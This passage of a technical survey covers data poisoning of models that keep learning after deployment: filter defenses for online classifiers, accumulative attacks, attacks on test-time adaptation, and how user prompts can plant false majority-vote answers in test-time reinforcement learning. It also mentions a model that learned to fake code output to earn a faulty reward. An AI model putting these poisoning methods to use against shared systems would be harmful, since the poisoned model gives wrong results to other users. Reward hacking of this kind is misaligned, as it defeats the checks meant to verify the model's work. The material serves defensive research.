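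In that calculation, the attacker can alter every label. If the attacker can only flip the labels of a randomly chosen share of the examples, the multiplier is 1 minus twice that share, so reversing the classifier requires flipping more than half the labels. An attacker with a small share needs to exaggerate labels beyond their normal range or choose examples with an unusually large effect.

### Four filters and how they fail

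Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, asked how quickly an attacker can move a linear classifier to a chosen target when a filter inspects each example before training. They call a defense weak if a simple attack needs only a fixed number of additional examples for each tenfold reduction in the classifier's distance from the target.

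A linear classifier learns by adding or subtracting a multiple of each input to or from its weights, depending on the label. To push the weights in a certain direction, the attacker needs an input that points that way and that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts all inputs near zero, the attacker can choose any direction, because those inputs point in every direction.

| Defense | What it accepts | When poisoning is rapid | When the target is unreachable |
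|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Inputs up to a maximum size | Always | Never |
| Trusted labeling | Inputs of limited size, labeled by someone other than the attacker | Correctly labeled inputs of every small size push directly toward the target | The acceptable examples fit in a convex region that contains no push toward the target |
| Distance to class average | Inputs close to the average for their label | The accepted region for either label includes zero | Both averages push away from the target, and the limit is too tight to accept anything that pushes toward it |
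| Slab | Inputs close to the class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | The accepted region for either label includes zero | Neither region includes zero, and the target requires a push against the direction that separates the classes |

A tighter size limit slows the attack because each example has less effect, but it also discards honest data. With trusted labeling, the attack can be anything from rapid to impossible when some acceptable examples push toward the target but small ones do not.

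Wang and colleagues tested all of these except trusted labeling on tumor records, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The slab was the strongest. It could keep 70 to 80 percent of honest examples while staying in the range where the theory rules out a successful attack. Both filters based on class averages had an important advantage in these tests, because the operator calculated the averages from clean data the attacker could not alter. A service that recalculates them from its own traffic would face the moving-limit problem that Kloft and Laskov analyzed.

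An attacker who reaches a target at the end of training may still do little harm along the way, because clean examples keep correcting the model. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme tasks. In each, the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the only defense is a size limit.

In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Any clean example is enough to learn the whole rule, so a single clean example can repair the damage from a poisoned one. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10 percent of the clean examples.

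The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. A poisoned example can push against all 10,000 at once, each a hundredth as hard as a clean example pushes on its one feature. About a hundred poisoned examples can therefore undo what the classifier learned from 10,000 clean ones, and the attacker gets to add a thousand in the time those clean ones take to arrive. Wang and colleagues prove that, with more than 99 percent probability, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

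The experiments followed the same pattern when attackers supplied 10 percent of the stream. Errors were lowest on the tumor records, which have nine features, and highest on the film reviews, where attacks against weak filters caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Filters usually worked best when they kept 70 or 90 percent of the honest data, because a stricter filter slowed learning as well as poisoning.

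### Damage that appears in a single update

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to work even if the operator plans to stop training as soon as accuracy starts to fall. Early batches prepare the model while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged, and then one more batch causes a sudden drop.

Training on a batch moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on that batch. This normally reduces the error on other data too, because the direction that would most reduce that error is similar. The attacker looks for weights at which the two directions conflict, so that training on the final batch makes the model worse at everything else. Each preparatory batch has to push the model roughly where honest data would, which preserves accuracy, while slightly increasing the conflict. The final batch can consist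 of ordinary, unaltered data.

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. How far its accuracy dropped depended heavily on what the attacker could alter.

| What the attacker altered | Preparation | Accuracy before the final batch | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| All images in each batch | Yes | 81.2% | 70.1% |
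| 10% of images in each batch | Yes | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| Training updates | None | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Training updates | Yes | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The most severe result, a fall to 27.7 percent, comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which users' devices calculate changes to the model and send a server those changes instead of their data. The attacker altered the changes directly, which a chatbot user cannot do. When the attacker controlled only the images, preparation increased the drop from about 3 points to 11. That attacker could still see the model's weights and use them to calculate each alteration.

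An operator who tests every new version before putting it into service would catch the drop. Restoring the previous version would not fully solve the problem, because that version already contains the preparation. The operator would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack began, and the accuracy record would do little to show when that was.

Less informed attackers can still do damage. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) studied image models that learn a series of tasks. The attacker could not see the model or the data for other tasks, and only applied standard image corruptions to the current task's data. The corrupted data reduced the model's performance on earlier tasks and its ability to learn new ones.

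### Limits that hold against every strategy

A certificate is a proven limit on the harm any attacker can cause under stated conditions, whereas experiments can only show that a defense stops the attacks someone has thought of. Most earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived certificates for attackers who watch every update and choose the next input accordingly.

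Their method uses a scoring function V, which assigns a number to each possible state of the model. For any choice of V, the long-run average harm is no greater than the largest possible value of

harm(w) + expected V(next w) − V(w),

taken over every model state w and every input the attacker may send. Over a long period the increases and decreases in V cancel out, so including them does not change the average harm, and an average can never exceed the maximum.

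To test the method on the running average, let the harm be the shift, w − μ, and let V(w) = w/η. One update changes V by x − w, which on average is (1 − ε)μ + εa − w. Adding the harm leaves ε(a − μ). This does not depend on the current estimate w, so an attacker gains nothing on average from seeing it. If clipping keeps a within 3 standard deviations of μ and ε is 5 percent, the certificate is 0.15 standard deviations, the same as the shift calculated for an attacker who always sends the same value.

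For most models, finding a V that gives a useful limit is much harder. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested classifiers on pairs of image categories with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned, and none of three kinds of attack exceeded the certified limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model, which predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's response. Some combinations of learning rate and penalty on large weights gave far better protection than others, so an operator can use the certificates to choose training settings before an attack.

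The guarantee concerns a long-run average and assumes that poisoned inputs arrive at random. An attacker with many accounts could send all the poisoned inputs in the hour before a checkpoint. In the running-average example, twelve clipped inputs in a row produce an error of 0.34, more than twice the certified average.

### From linear classifiers to large neural networks

Some of these findings extend to neural networks. Margiotta and colleagues saw the same sudden collapse in accuracy in three image networks, although they trained only the last layer of the two larger ones. Pang and colleagues showed that preparation works on an 18-layer network. Timing will probably also matter in any model that learns from a sequence, and subjects with few honest examples, such as the supplier's name in the SpamBayes attack, will probably be easier to poison.

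The exact formulas and guarantees do not extend to deep networks. In a linear classifier, a given input always moves the weights along the same line, so we can work out which targets a filter prevents an attacker from reaching. In a deep network, an example's effect depends on all the current weights, and training on one subject can change answers on another. Bose and colleagues leave certificates for deep networks to future work. We also can't assume that the attacker's share of the data matters most, as it does for the running average, because Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more in large models.

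Most of the attackers in these studies also have advantages over ordinary users, since they typically know the model's weights and can adjust an input by tiny amounts. This makes the attacks harder to carry out against a commercial service, but it doesn't weaken the certificates, which already allow for an attacker who knows everything.

In another respect the theory is too optimistic about deployed systems, because it assumes that honest data stay the same whatever happens to the model. When a system trains on pseudo-labels, its own answers become part of the data, and a poisoned model produces poisoned labels even for honest users. Suppose that in the running-average example 90 percent of the honest inputs are replaced by the program's current estimate, so they no longer pull it back toward μ. With 5 percent of inputs still coming from the attacker and clipped at 3 standard deviations,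 the shift rises from 0.15 to 1.03 standard deviations.

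## Image classifiers that adapt to each incoming batch

Test-time adaptation applies this kind of self-training to image classifiers. A classifier trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes when the camera is out of focus or snow is falling. Because nobody has labeled the new images, the system adjusts itself as they arrive, using only the images and its own predictions. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024), a network misclassified 44 percent of heavily corrupted pictures without adaptation and 16 to 21 percent with it, depending on the method.

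The drawback is that the result for one image can depend on other people's images. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that an attacker could exploit this just by submitting pictures for classification, without supplying any labels or ratings.

### How one user's image affects another's result

Adaptation methods usually process images in batches, and a batch can contain images from many users. Inside the network, each picture becomes a large set of numerical features, which the network rescales at many of its layers. For a feature with value h, this step, called batch normalization, computes

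z = (h − μ) / σ,

where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation. An ordinary classifier keeps the μ and σ it calculated during training. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recalculates them from the current batch, which helps when fog, for example, shifts a feature in every image by a similar amount.

Suppose a batch contains 190 ordinary images, and one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across them. An attacker adds 10 images where that feature has a value of 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. Normalization now turns a value of 0.3 in a user's image into −0.08. Many networks set negative values to zero next, so the feature is lost from that user's image even though nobody has altered the image. A real attacker shifts many features at once, choosing the shifts that push the image toward a particular wrong label.

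Other methods also change the weights. A common one, TENT, tries to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty. If the model gives class k a probability pₖ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

which is close to zero when almost all the probability is on one class. After each batch, TENT takes a training step that lowers the entropy. If the model thinks a picture is 60 percent likely to show a cat and 40 percent likely to show a dog, the step pushes it toward "cat," whether or not that is right. Related methods use the model's predictions as pseudo-labels.

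Recalculated statistics affect only images in the same batch, whereas weight changes carry over and can affect other users' images in later batches. Weight updates are also more relevant to large language models, which generally normalize each input separately but can train on their own answers, as in TTRL.

### The 2023 attack

Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. To make the model misclassify a chosen image, the attacker repeats three operations on a private copy of the model.

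1. Combine the malicious images with the rest of the batch and calculate the normalization statistics.
2. Check how much probability the model gives to the wrong label for the target image.
3. Adjust the pixels of the malicious images to raise that probability.

The calculation usually ignores changes to the weights, so the attacker does not need to know which adaptation method the service uses. The main tests placed no limits on how the malicious images could look.

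Each trial used a batch of 200 images, with a randomly chosen target and wrong label. The datasets were corrupted versions of standard image collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 categories. The table gives the attack success rate for normalization alone, TENT and four pseudo-label methods.

| Dataset | Malicious images | Normalization only | TENT | Pseudo-label methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 26% | 23% | 23–25% |
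| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55% | 46% | 46–49% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 93% | 84% | 83–87% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 47% | 26% | 26–32% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 94% | 73% | 72–87% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100% | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 81% | 76% | 58–70% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99% | 99% | 93–97% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When Wu and colleagues allowed only nearly invisible changes to ordinary pictures, 32 malicious images were still enough for a success rate close to 100 percent on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the attack that tried to preserve the results for the rest of the batch succeeded more than 75 percent of the time and reduced accuracy on other users' images by only about 2 percentage points.

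These success rates show that one customer's images can control another customer's result in the same batch. They do not measure lasting damage to the model.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues tried to cause as many errors as possible across the batch. With TENT, 40 malicious images raised the error rate on other users' images from 10 to 27 percent on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 45 to 75 percent. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this version of the attack requires the correct labels of the other images, which even an insider would not have. They repeated it on CIFAR-10-C with a different network. The attack raised TENT's error rate from 20 to 34 percent when it used the correct labels, but only to 21 percent when it used the model's own predictions.

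Rifat and colleagues then designed an attack that needs no labels. It moves the internal features of the other images away from the average for their predicted class, and it raised TENT's error rate to 38 percent. The error rate still reached 36 percent when the attacker knew only the model's original weights, so a lack of labels does not make the system safe. This correction does not affect the success rates in the table, because an attacker who targets one image picks the wrong label they want the model to assign and does not need the correct labels.

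A service can limit the attack by mixing the batch statistics with those stored from training, which an attacker cannot alter. Wu and colleagues gave the stored statistics 60 percent of the weight and used them alone in some of the last layers. This roughly halved the success rate of 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker could compensate by sending more images. Rifat and colleagues found a smaller benefit against their own attack. When the model adapted through normalization alone, giving the stored statistics 80 percent of the weight reduced the error rate under attack from 39 to 34 percent, compared with 20 percent without an attack.

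### A test with an ordinary user's view

Su and colleagues argued that such experiments exaggerated the danger, and they removed three assumptions. Their attacker can see the original model, which is often public, but not the current weights. The attacker also cannot see other users' images, and has to send the poison while other people are using the service instead of delivering it all before adaptation begins. The malicious images arrive in separate batches between those of honest users, so the harm has to persist in the model after the attacker's batch has been processed.

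To make up for the missing information, the attacker trains a substitute model, which starts as a copy of the original. After each submission, the attacker adjusts the substitute to match the probabilities the service returned, then uses it to design the next images. The attacker keeps these images' internal features close to those of clean pictures so that the damage carries over to honest users' images.

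Su and colleagues designed two kinds of malicious image. One makes the model spread its probability evenly over all the wrong labels, which produces large updates in methods that minimize entropy. The other makes the model confident in a wrong label, so the image gets past filters that skip images the model is unsure about. The next table shows error rates on honest users' CIFAR-10-C images. For the 2023 attack, they used a version adapted to the new restrictions. The last column gives the error rates under the more damaging of their own two attacks.

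| Method | How it adapts | No attack | 2023 attack, adapted | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | Minimizes entropy | 20% | 26% | 74% |
| RPL | Trains on its own predictions, allowing for some errors | 21% | 22% | 72% |
| EATA | Skips uncertain images and limits forgetting | 18% | 19% | 45% |
| TTAC | Matches features to those of the training data | 17% | 19% | 34% |
| SAR | Filters images and seeks stable weights | 19% | 19% | 27% |
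| CoTTA | Averages weights slowly, uses altered copies of images and resets some weights | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| ROID | Keeps mixing in the original weights | 16% | 18% | 19% |

Under these restrictions, the 2023 attack raised the average error rate across the seven methods only from 18 to 20 percent. The new attack pushed the error rates of TENT and RPL far above the unadapted model's 44 percent, but CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all the benefit of adapting. The claim that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed" therefore holds for only some of them.

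Keeping the current weights secret gave little protection. Against TENT, the attacker did as well with a substitute model as with the real weights. Against EATA, the error rate was 45 percent with the substitute and 52 percent with the real weights.

The test is less realistic in volume, because the attacker supplied half of all the images, a share that would be hard to reach on a busy service. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 30 percent of its full range, about ten times the limit that Wu and colleagues described as almost imperceptible. The results show which methods survive heavy poisoning by an attacker without an insider's help, but not how much harm an attacker with 1 percent of the traffic could do.

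CoTTA and ROID were also less secure on ImageNet-C. An attacker who made misleading images with a standard method and concentrated them in a short period raised CoTTA's error rate from 63 to 72 percent and ROID's from 50 to 60 percent. Both still made fewer errors than the unadapted model, which got 82 percent wrong.

### Why some methods hold up

To find out which features protect a model, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C.

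| Features | Error under uncertain images | Error under confident images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization only | 74% | 54% |
| Also skip uncertain images | 36% | 46% |
| Also train on altered copies | 20% | 24% |
| Also average the weights slowly | 20% | 20% |

The altered copies have different colors, positions or other details but should receive the same label. A malicious image depends on precise pixel values, which these changes disturb. Slow averaging works like the running average of request sizes in the previous section. The service keeps one set of weights that learns quickly and another, w, that follows it:

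w ← 0.999w + 0.001w′,

where w′ is the fast-learning set. The slow weights supply the answers that guide further training, so a brief burst of bad updates hardly moves them.

A simpler attack exploits the altered copies. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model and does not edit images. The attacker collects correctly labeled pictures from one category, submits them and keeps those that the model gets wrong. If the model classifies a picture of a deer as a horse, the attacker submits the picture again, and the model trains on "horse" as if it were correct. Training on altered copies of the picture spreads the mistake to similar deer, and the attacker can then add some of those to the pictures to resubmit. Eventually the model may stop recognizing deer altogether.

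Hoang and colleagues ran this attack for 500 rounds with batches of 64 images. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised ROID's average error rate from 29 to 47 percent, although ROID had withstood the attacks of Su and colleagues on the same dataset. CoTTA's error rate rose only from 43 to 44 percent. In a simpler test model, stronger alterations caused more damage, and slower averaging reduced the damage without eliminating it. A defense against doctored pixels can therefore help an attacker who submits genuine photographs. Software that looks for tampered images would not flag them. The attack's main limitation is that the attacker has to occupy the stream for a long time, which might arouse suspicion.

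### Triggers and newer defenses

Defenders may notice an attack that ruins a whole category, because the model starts to predict one label too often. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, avoid this by attacking only images that contain a trigger, such as a small patch. An attacker could put a sticker on a physical object and wait for other people's cameras to capture it. The attacker knows the original model but not the current weights, the adaptation method or anyone else's images.

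The attacker prepares by simulating many batches using only their own pictures. Some serve as triggered images, some carry the malicious changes, and the rest stand in for honest users' images. The attacker adjusts the malicious changes until the model gives the triggered images the chosen label while its predictions for the stand-ins stay nearly the same.

Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 79 to 96 percent of triggered images in CIFAR-10-C, 67 to 93 percent in CIFAR-100-C and 88 to 97 percent in ImageNet-C. Without the malicious images, the trigger produced the chosen label less than 4 percent of the time. Skipping low-confidence images did not help, because the model's confidence was higher on malicious images than on benign ones. Normalizing with medians instead of means did not stop the attack either. CoTTA reduced the success rate to about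 13 percent, but the rate rose to 41 percent when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images.

This attack requires the malicious and triggered images to be in the same batch, a condition that Su and colleagues had dropped. A service could block the attack by never mixing customers' images in one batch, but a customer who sends only a few images would then provide too little data for reliable statistics. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem but usually perform worse.

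Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a defense that works with existing adaptation methods. For each image, the system makes several copies, blurred or filtered to weaken fine pixel changes. It discards whichever version, original or copy, has features that differ most from the others, and combines the predictions for the rest. The adaptation method then trains on the combined prediction. In an attacked image, the malicious pattern survives mainly in the original, so the system tends to discard the original. Koziak and Guo report better resistance to attack on three image collections, with competitive accuracy on clean images. Their defense would probably help less against Hoang and colleagues' attack, because every version of a genuine but misclassified photograph may receive the same wrong label.

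## Majority-vote rewards: how wrong the labels can be

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a language model trains on its own wrong answer whenever that answer wins the majority vote among its rollouts. The method suits questions with a short final answer that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. How much harm a user can do by submitting questions depends on how wrong the vote can be, and on whether training on a wrong answer to one question changes the model's answers to others.

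### The algorithm and its results

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method. For each question, the training program takes these steps.

1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current model. Zuo and colleagues used 64.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout, ignoring the reasoning that led to it.
3. Count the answers and take the most common one as the pseudo-label.
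4. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Update the weights to make the rewarded rollouts more likely. To save computation, Zuo and colleagues used only 32 of the 64 rollouts here.
6. Move on to the next question, where the updated model casts the votes.

The update in step 5 compares each rollout with the others in its group. A rollout with reward r has the advantage

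A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If 24 of 32 rollouts match the pseudo-label, each of them has an advantage of about 0.6 and each of the other eight about −1.7. If all 32 match, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

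Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL on three sets of competition math problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after training for some of the models, which come from the openly available Qwen and Llama families.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
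| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Each model trained on the same questions it was tested on, without the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on test sets it had not trained on. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as a copy trained with the correct answers.

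These gains are surprising because the votes were often wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37 percent of its pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92 percent of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of all answers. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 17 percent of the rollouts, while 3 percent give the right answer. The 17 percent wrongly earn a reward and the 3 percent wrongly miss one, but the other 80 percent are wrong and correctly earn nothing.

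Most of the 92 percent are therefore wrong rollouts that received no reward. When a question's pseudo-label is wrong, every rollout that earns a reward is wrong.

### Two sources of wrong votes

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a vote into two parts. The first comes from sampling, because a model that usually gives the right answer can still produce a group of rollouts in which the wrong answer wins. The second arises when the model's most common answer is wrong.

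Their analysis assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of independent rollouts, m. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is right. Let B be 1 if the model favors the wrong answer and 0 if it favors the right one. Let V be the probability that the sampled vote goes against the model's usual preference. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V),

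and V shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If the model is more likely to give the right answer, the probability of a wrong pseudo-label is V, and more rollouts reduce it. If the model is more likely to give the wrong answer, the probability is 1 − V, and more rollouts raise it toward 1. The next table gives these probabilities, calculated from the binomial distribution.

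| Chance that a rollout is right | 1 rollout | 33 rollouts | 129 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 12% | 1% |
| 55% | 45% | 28% | 13% |
| 45% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| 40% | 60% | 88% | 99% |

The exponential limit is much looser than these figures. For 33 rollouts at 55 percent, it guarantees only that the error is below 85 percent.

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so an answer can win with far less than half the vote, whether it is right or wrong. If the model's answers to a question were as scattered as they were on AIME 2024, an attacker would need to get only about a sixth of the rollouts to give the same false answer.

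Wang and colleagues designed a training method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. The method addresses only the sampling error, because it can't distinguish a decisive vote for a wrong answer from one for a right answer. On ordinary questions, agreement is still evidence that an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on MATH-500 with 64 rollouts per question, in which frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. An attacker can look for or write questions where frequent answers are wrong.

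### From the attacker's question to other people's answers

When the attacker writes the question, the pseudo-label can be almost any answer the model can be led to repeat. The prompt can supply a false answer and ask the model to finish with it, much as the wag prompt supplied a false sentence. If the model usually complies, extra rollouts only make the false answer more likely to win the vote.

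The advantage formula does limit the attack, because a prompt that always produces the same answer has no effect. The total push on the weights is greatest when about half the rollouts match the pseudo-label, so the attacker wants a prompt that the model follows often enough to win the vote but not every time.

The vote compares only final answers, but the update changes the probability of the whole rollout. If the rollouts that reach the winning answer also contain a false claim or a bad habit, training reinforces that too. Text that appears equally often in winning and losing rollouts gets little net reinforcement, so the attacker has to make the unwanted text more common in the winning rollouts.

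Whether any of this affects other users depends on how the update generalizes through the shared weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that when a model trains on a batch of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1 percent of the change in its answers to each question comes from training on that question. This held for every model tested. In one small Qwen model, a training step on a question changed the output for that question less than twice as much as a step on a different question did.

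The model is unlikely to learn a single planted answer, even on the attacker's own question. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The update from the whole batch still pushed the model toward the right answer on 82 percent of those, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found something similar on a smaller scale. They trained a model on each of six problems separately, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. For each problem, the most rewarded rollout was usually wrong. The model then correctly solved two unrelated problems it had previously got wrong.

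Neither study had an attacker choose the questions. An attacker could exploit the same shared weights, because if every question affects the answers to every other, many prompts that push in the same direction can change what the model tells everyone. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, saw such spillover when they mixed harmful prompts into a stream of mathematics problems. One model then often answered 0 whatever the problem.

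### Collapse without an attacker

Majority voting can also ruin a model without an attack. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, it did as well as a copy trained with the correct answers. Later, the rollouts agreed with one another more and more while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings altered when the collapse came but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

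The mathematics explains why agreement keeps rising. Let p be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version. If each round of training went all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent in three rounds. Real updates move it in the same direction, but less far. Under the formula, the majority answer's probability approaches 100 percent as long as that answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. Drift across a whole dataset is harder to predict, because each update also changes the answers to other questions.

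Starting models differ greatly in how long they train before collapsing, which He et al. define as having fewer than 1 percent of rewards correct. The original version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by about update 40 and a small Qwen model by update 200. A related Qwen model that had already trained on worked solutions kept more than 80 percent of its rewards correct throughout.

Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 updates, models collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems but not on 128 or fewer. In one test, He and colleagues deliberately chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial votes were wrong. The model became confident in its wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other tests. They conclude that small sets are safe because the model memorizes a few answers without changing its general behavior.

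Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this is not guaranteed. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which it could rarely solve. The votes were nearly always wrong, the share of rollouts that agreed approached 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero. In their tests, TTRL collapsed in 3 of 30 combinations of model and question set. In a fourth, accuracy fell from 39.5 to 10.9 percent without a complete collapse. The continuous stream of users' questions that a service trains on is closer to the large datasets that He and colleagues used than to the small ones.

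An average score can hide this damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes results from three models that trained on their own judgments. Their average accuracy stayed flat or rose, but they lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and gained it for only 0.7 percent.

### What prevents it

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the collapse to wrong pseudo-labels. In its experiments, accuracy improved at first and then fell rapidly, but it remained stable when the experimenters excluded the wrong labels from training. An operator who could identify every wrong label wouldn't need a vote, so the practical question is how little outside information is enough to prevent the collapse.

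Preventing collapse may not take many correct labels. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20 percent of the problems were enough when the experimenters chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In other experiments, the model trained on a majority answer only if Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, could confirm it. This worked about as well as training with the correct answers, averaging 35.40 percent on nine tests compared with 35.56 percent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that an outside tool can overturn a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote would otherwise grow from round to round.

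Other remedies rely on the model alone. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version, which kept voting accuracy stable in tests where it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a stricter threshold for accepting the majority answer, together with negative labels for answers that are probably wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, remedies without outside information can delay collapse but cannot correct a consistently wrong consensus. The underlying condition, according to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), is that the vote must be more accurate than a single rollout.

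The outside checks are the more promising defense against an attacker, but they work only where a program can establish the right answer. A program can check a sum, but not which of two suppliers a user should trust, and an attacker can phrase the supplier question as multiple choice. A strict threshold would not help if the attacker's prompt produced a strong majority.

### How much reward error training tolerates

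Developers often train models on problems with known answers, using a program that compares each response with the answer key. These checkers make mistakes too, and researchers have measured how many a model can tolerate. Let a be the share of wrong responses that the checker rewards and b the share of right responses it rejects. If the mistakes are otherwise random, they multiply the average push toward right answers by

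J = 1 − a − b.

If the checker misjudges 20 percent of correct responses and 20 percent of incorrect ones, J is 0.6 and the model learns more slowly. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give incorrect responses. Random label flips shrank the weights of Margiotta and colleagues' linear classifier by the same factor, J.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that broadly agree with the formula. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes J only 0.2, a Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent without the flips. But a Llama model collapsed at 30 percent, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another group of experiments, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

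Models can also tolerate many errors that resemble wrong votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers replaced. Llama did worse once 50 percent were replaced. In mathematics, its training rewards rose almost as fast with wrong answers as with right ones, which suggests it was learning the wrong answers.

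Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and introduced errors into a perfect checker.

| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects some right answers, or accepts some wrong ones, at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, as the model first has to abandon the format |
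| Accepts answers that are close to right | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

With the last fault, the model learned to write imitation code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent under the perfect checker and 64.3 percent under the "Certainly" fault. The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. A fault that affected very few responses at first could cause complete collapse, because the model learned to produce the word that earned the reward.

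Under majority voting, a stock answer can work like one of these words. Once most rollouts for every question end in 0, answering 0 always earns the full reward.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that even meaningless rewards could improve a model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. This could suggest that a reward's accuracy hardly matters, and so that poisoned rewards would do little harm.

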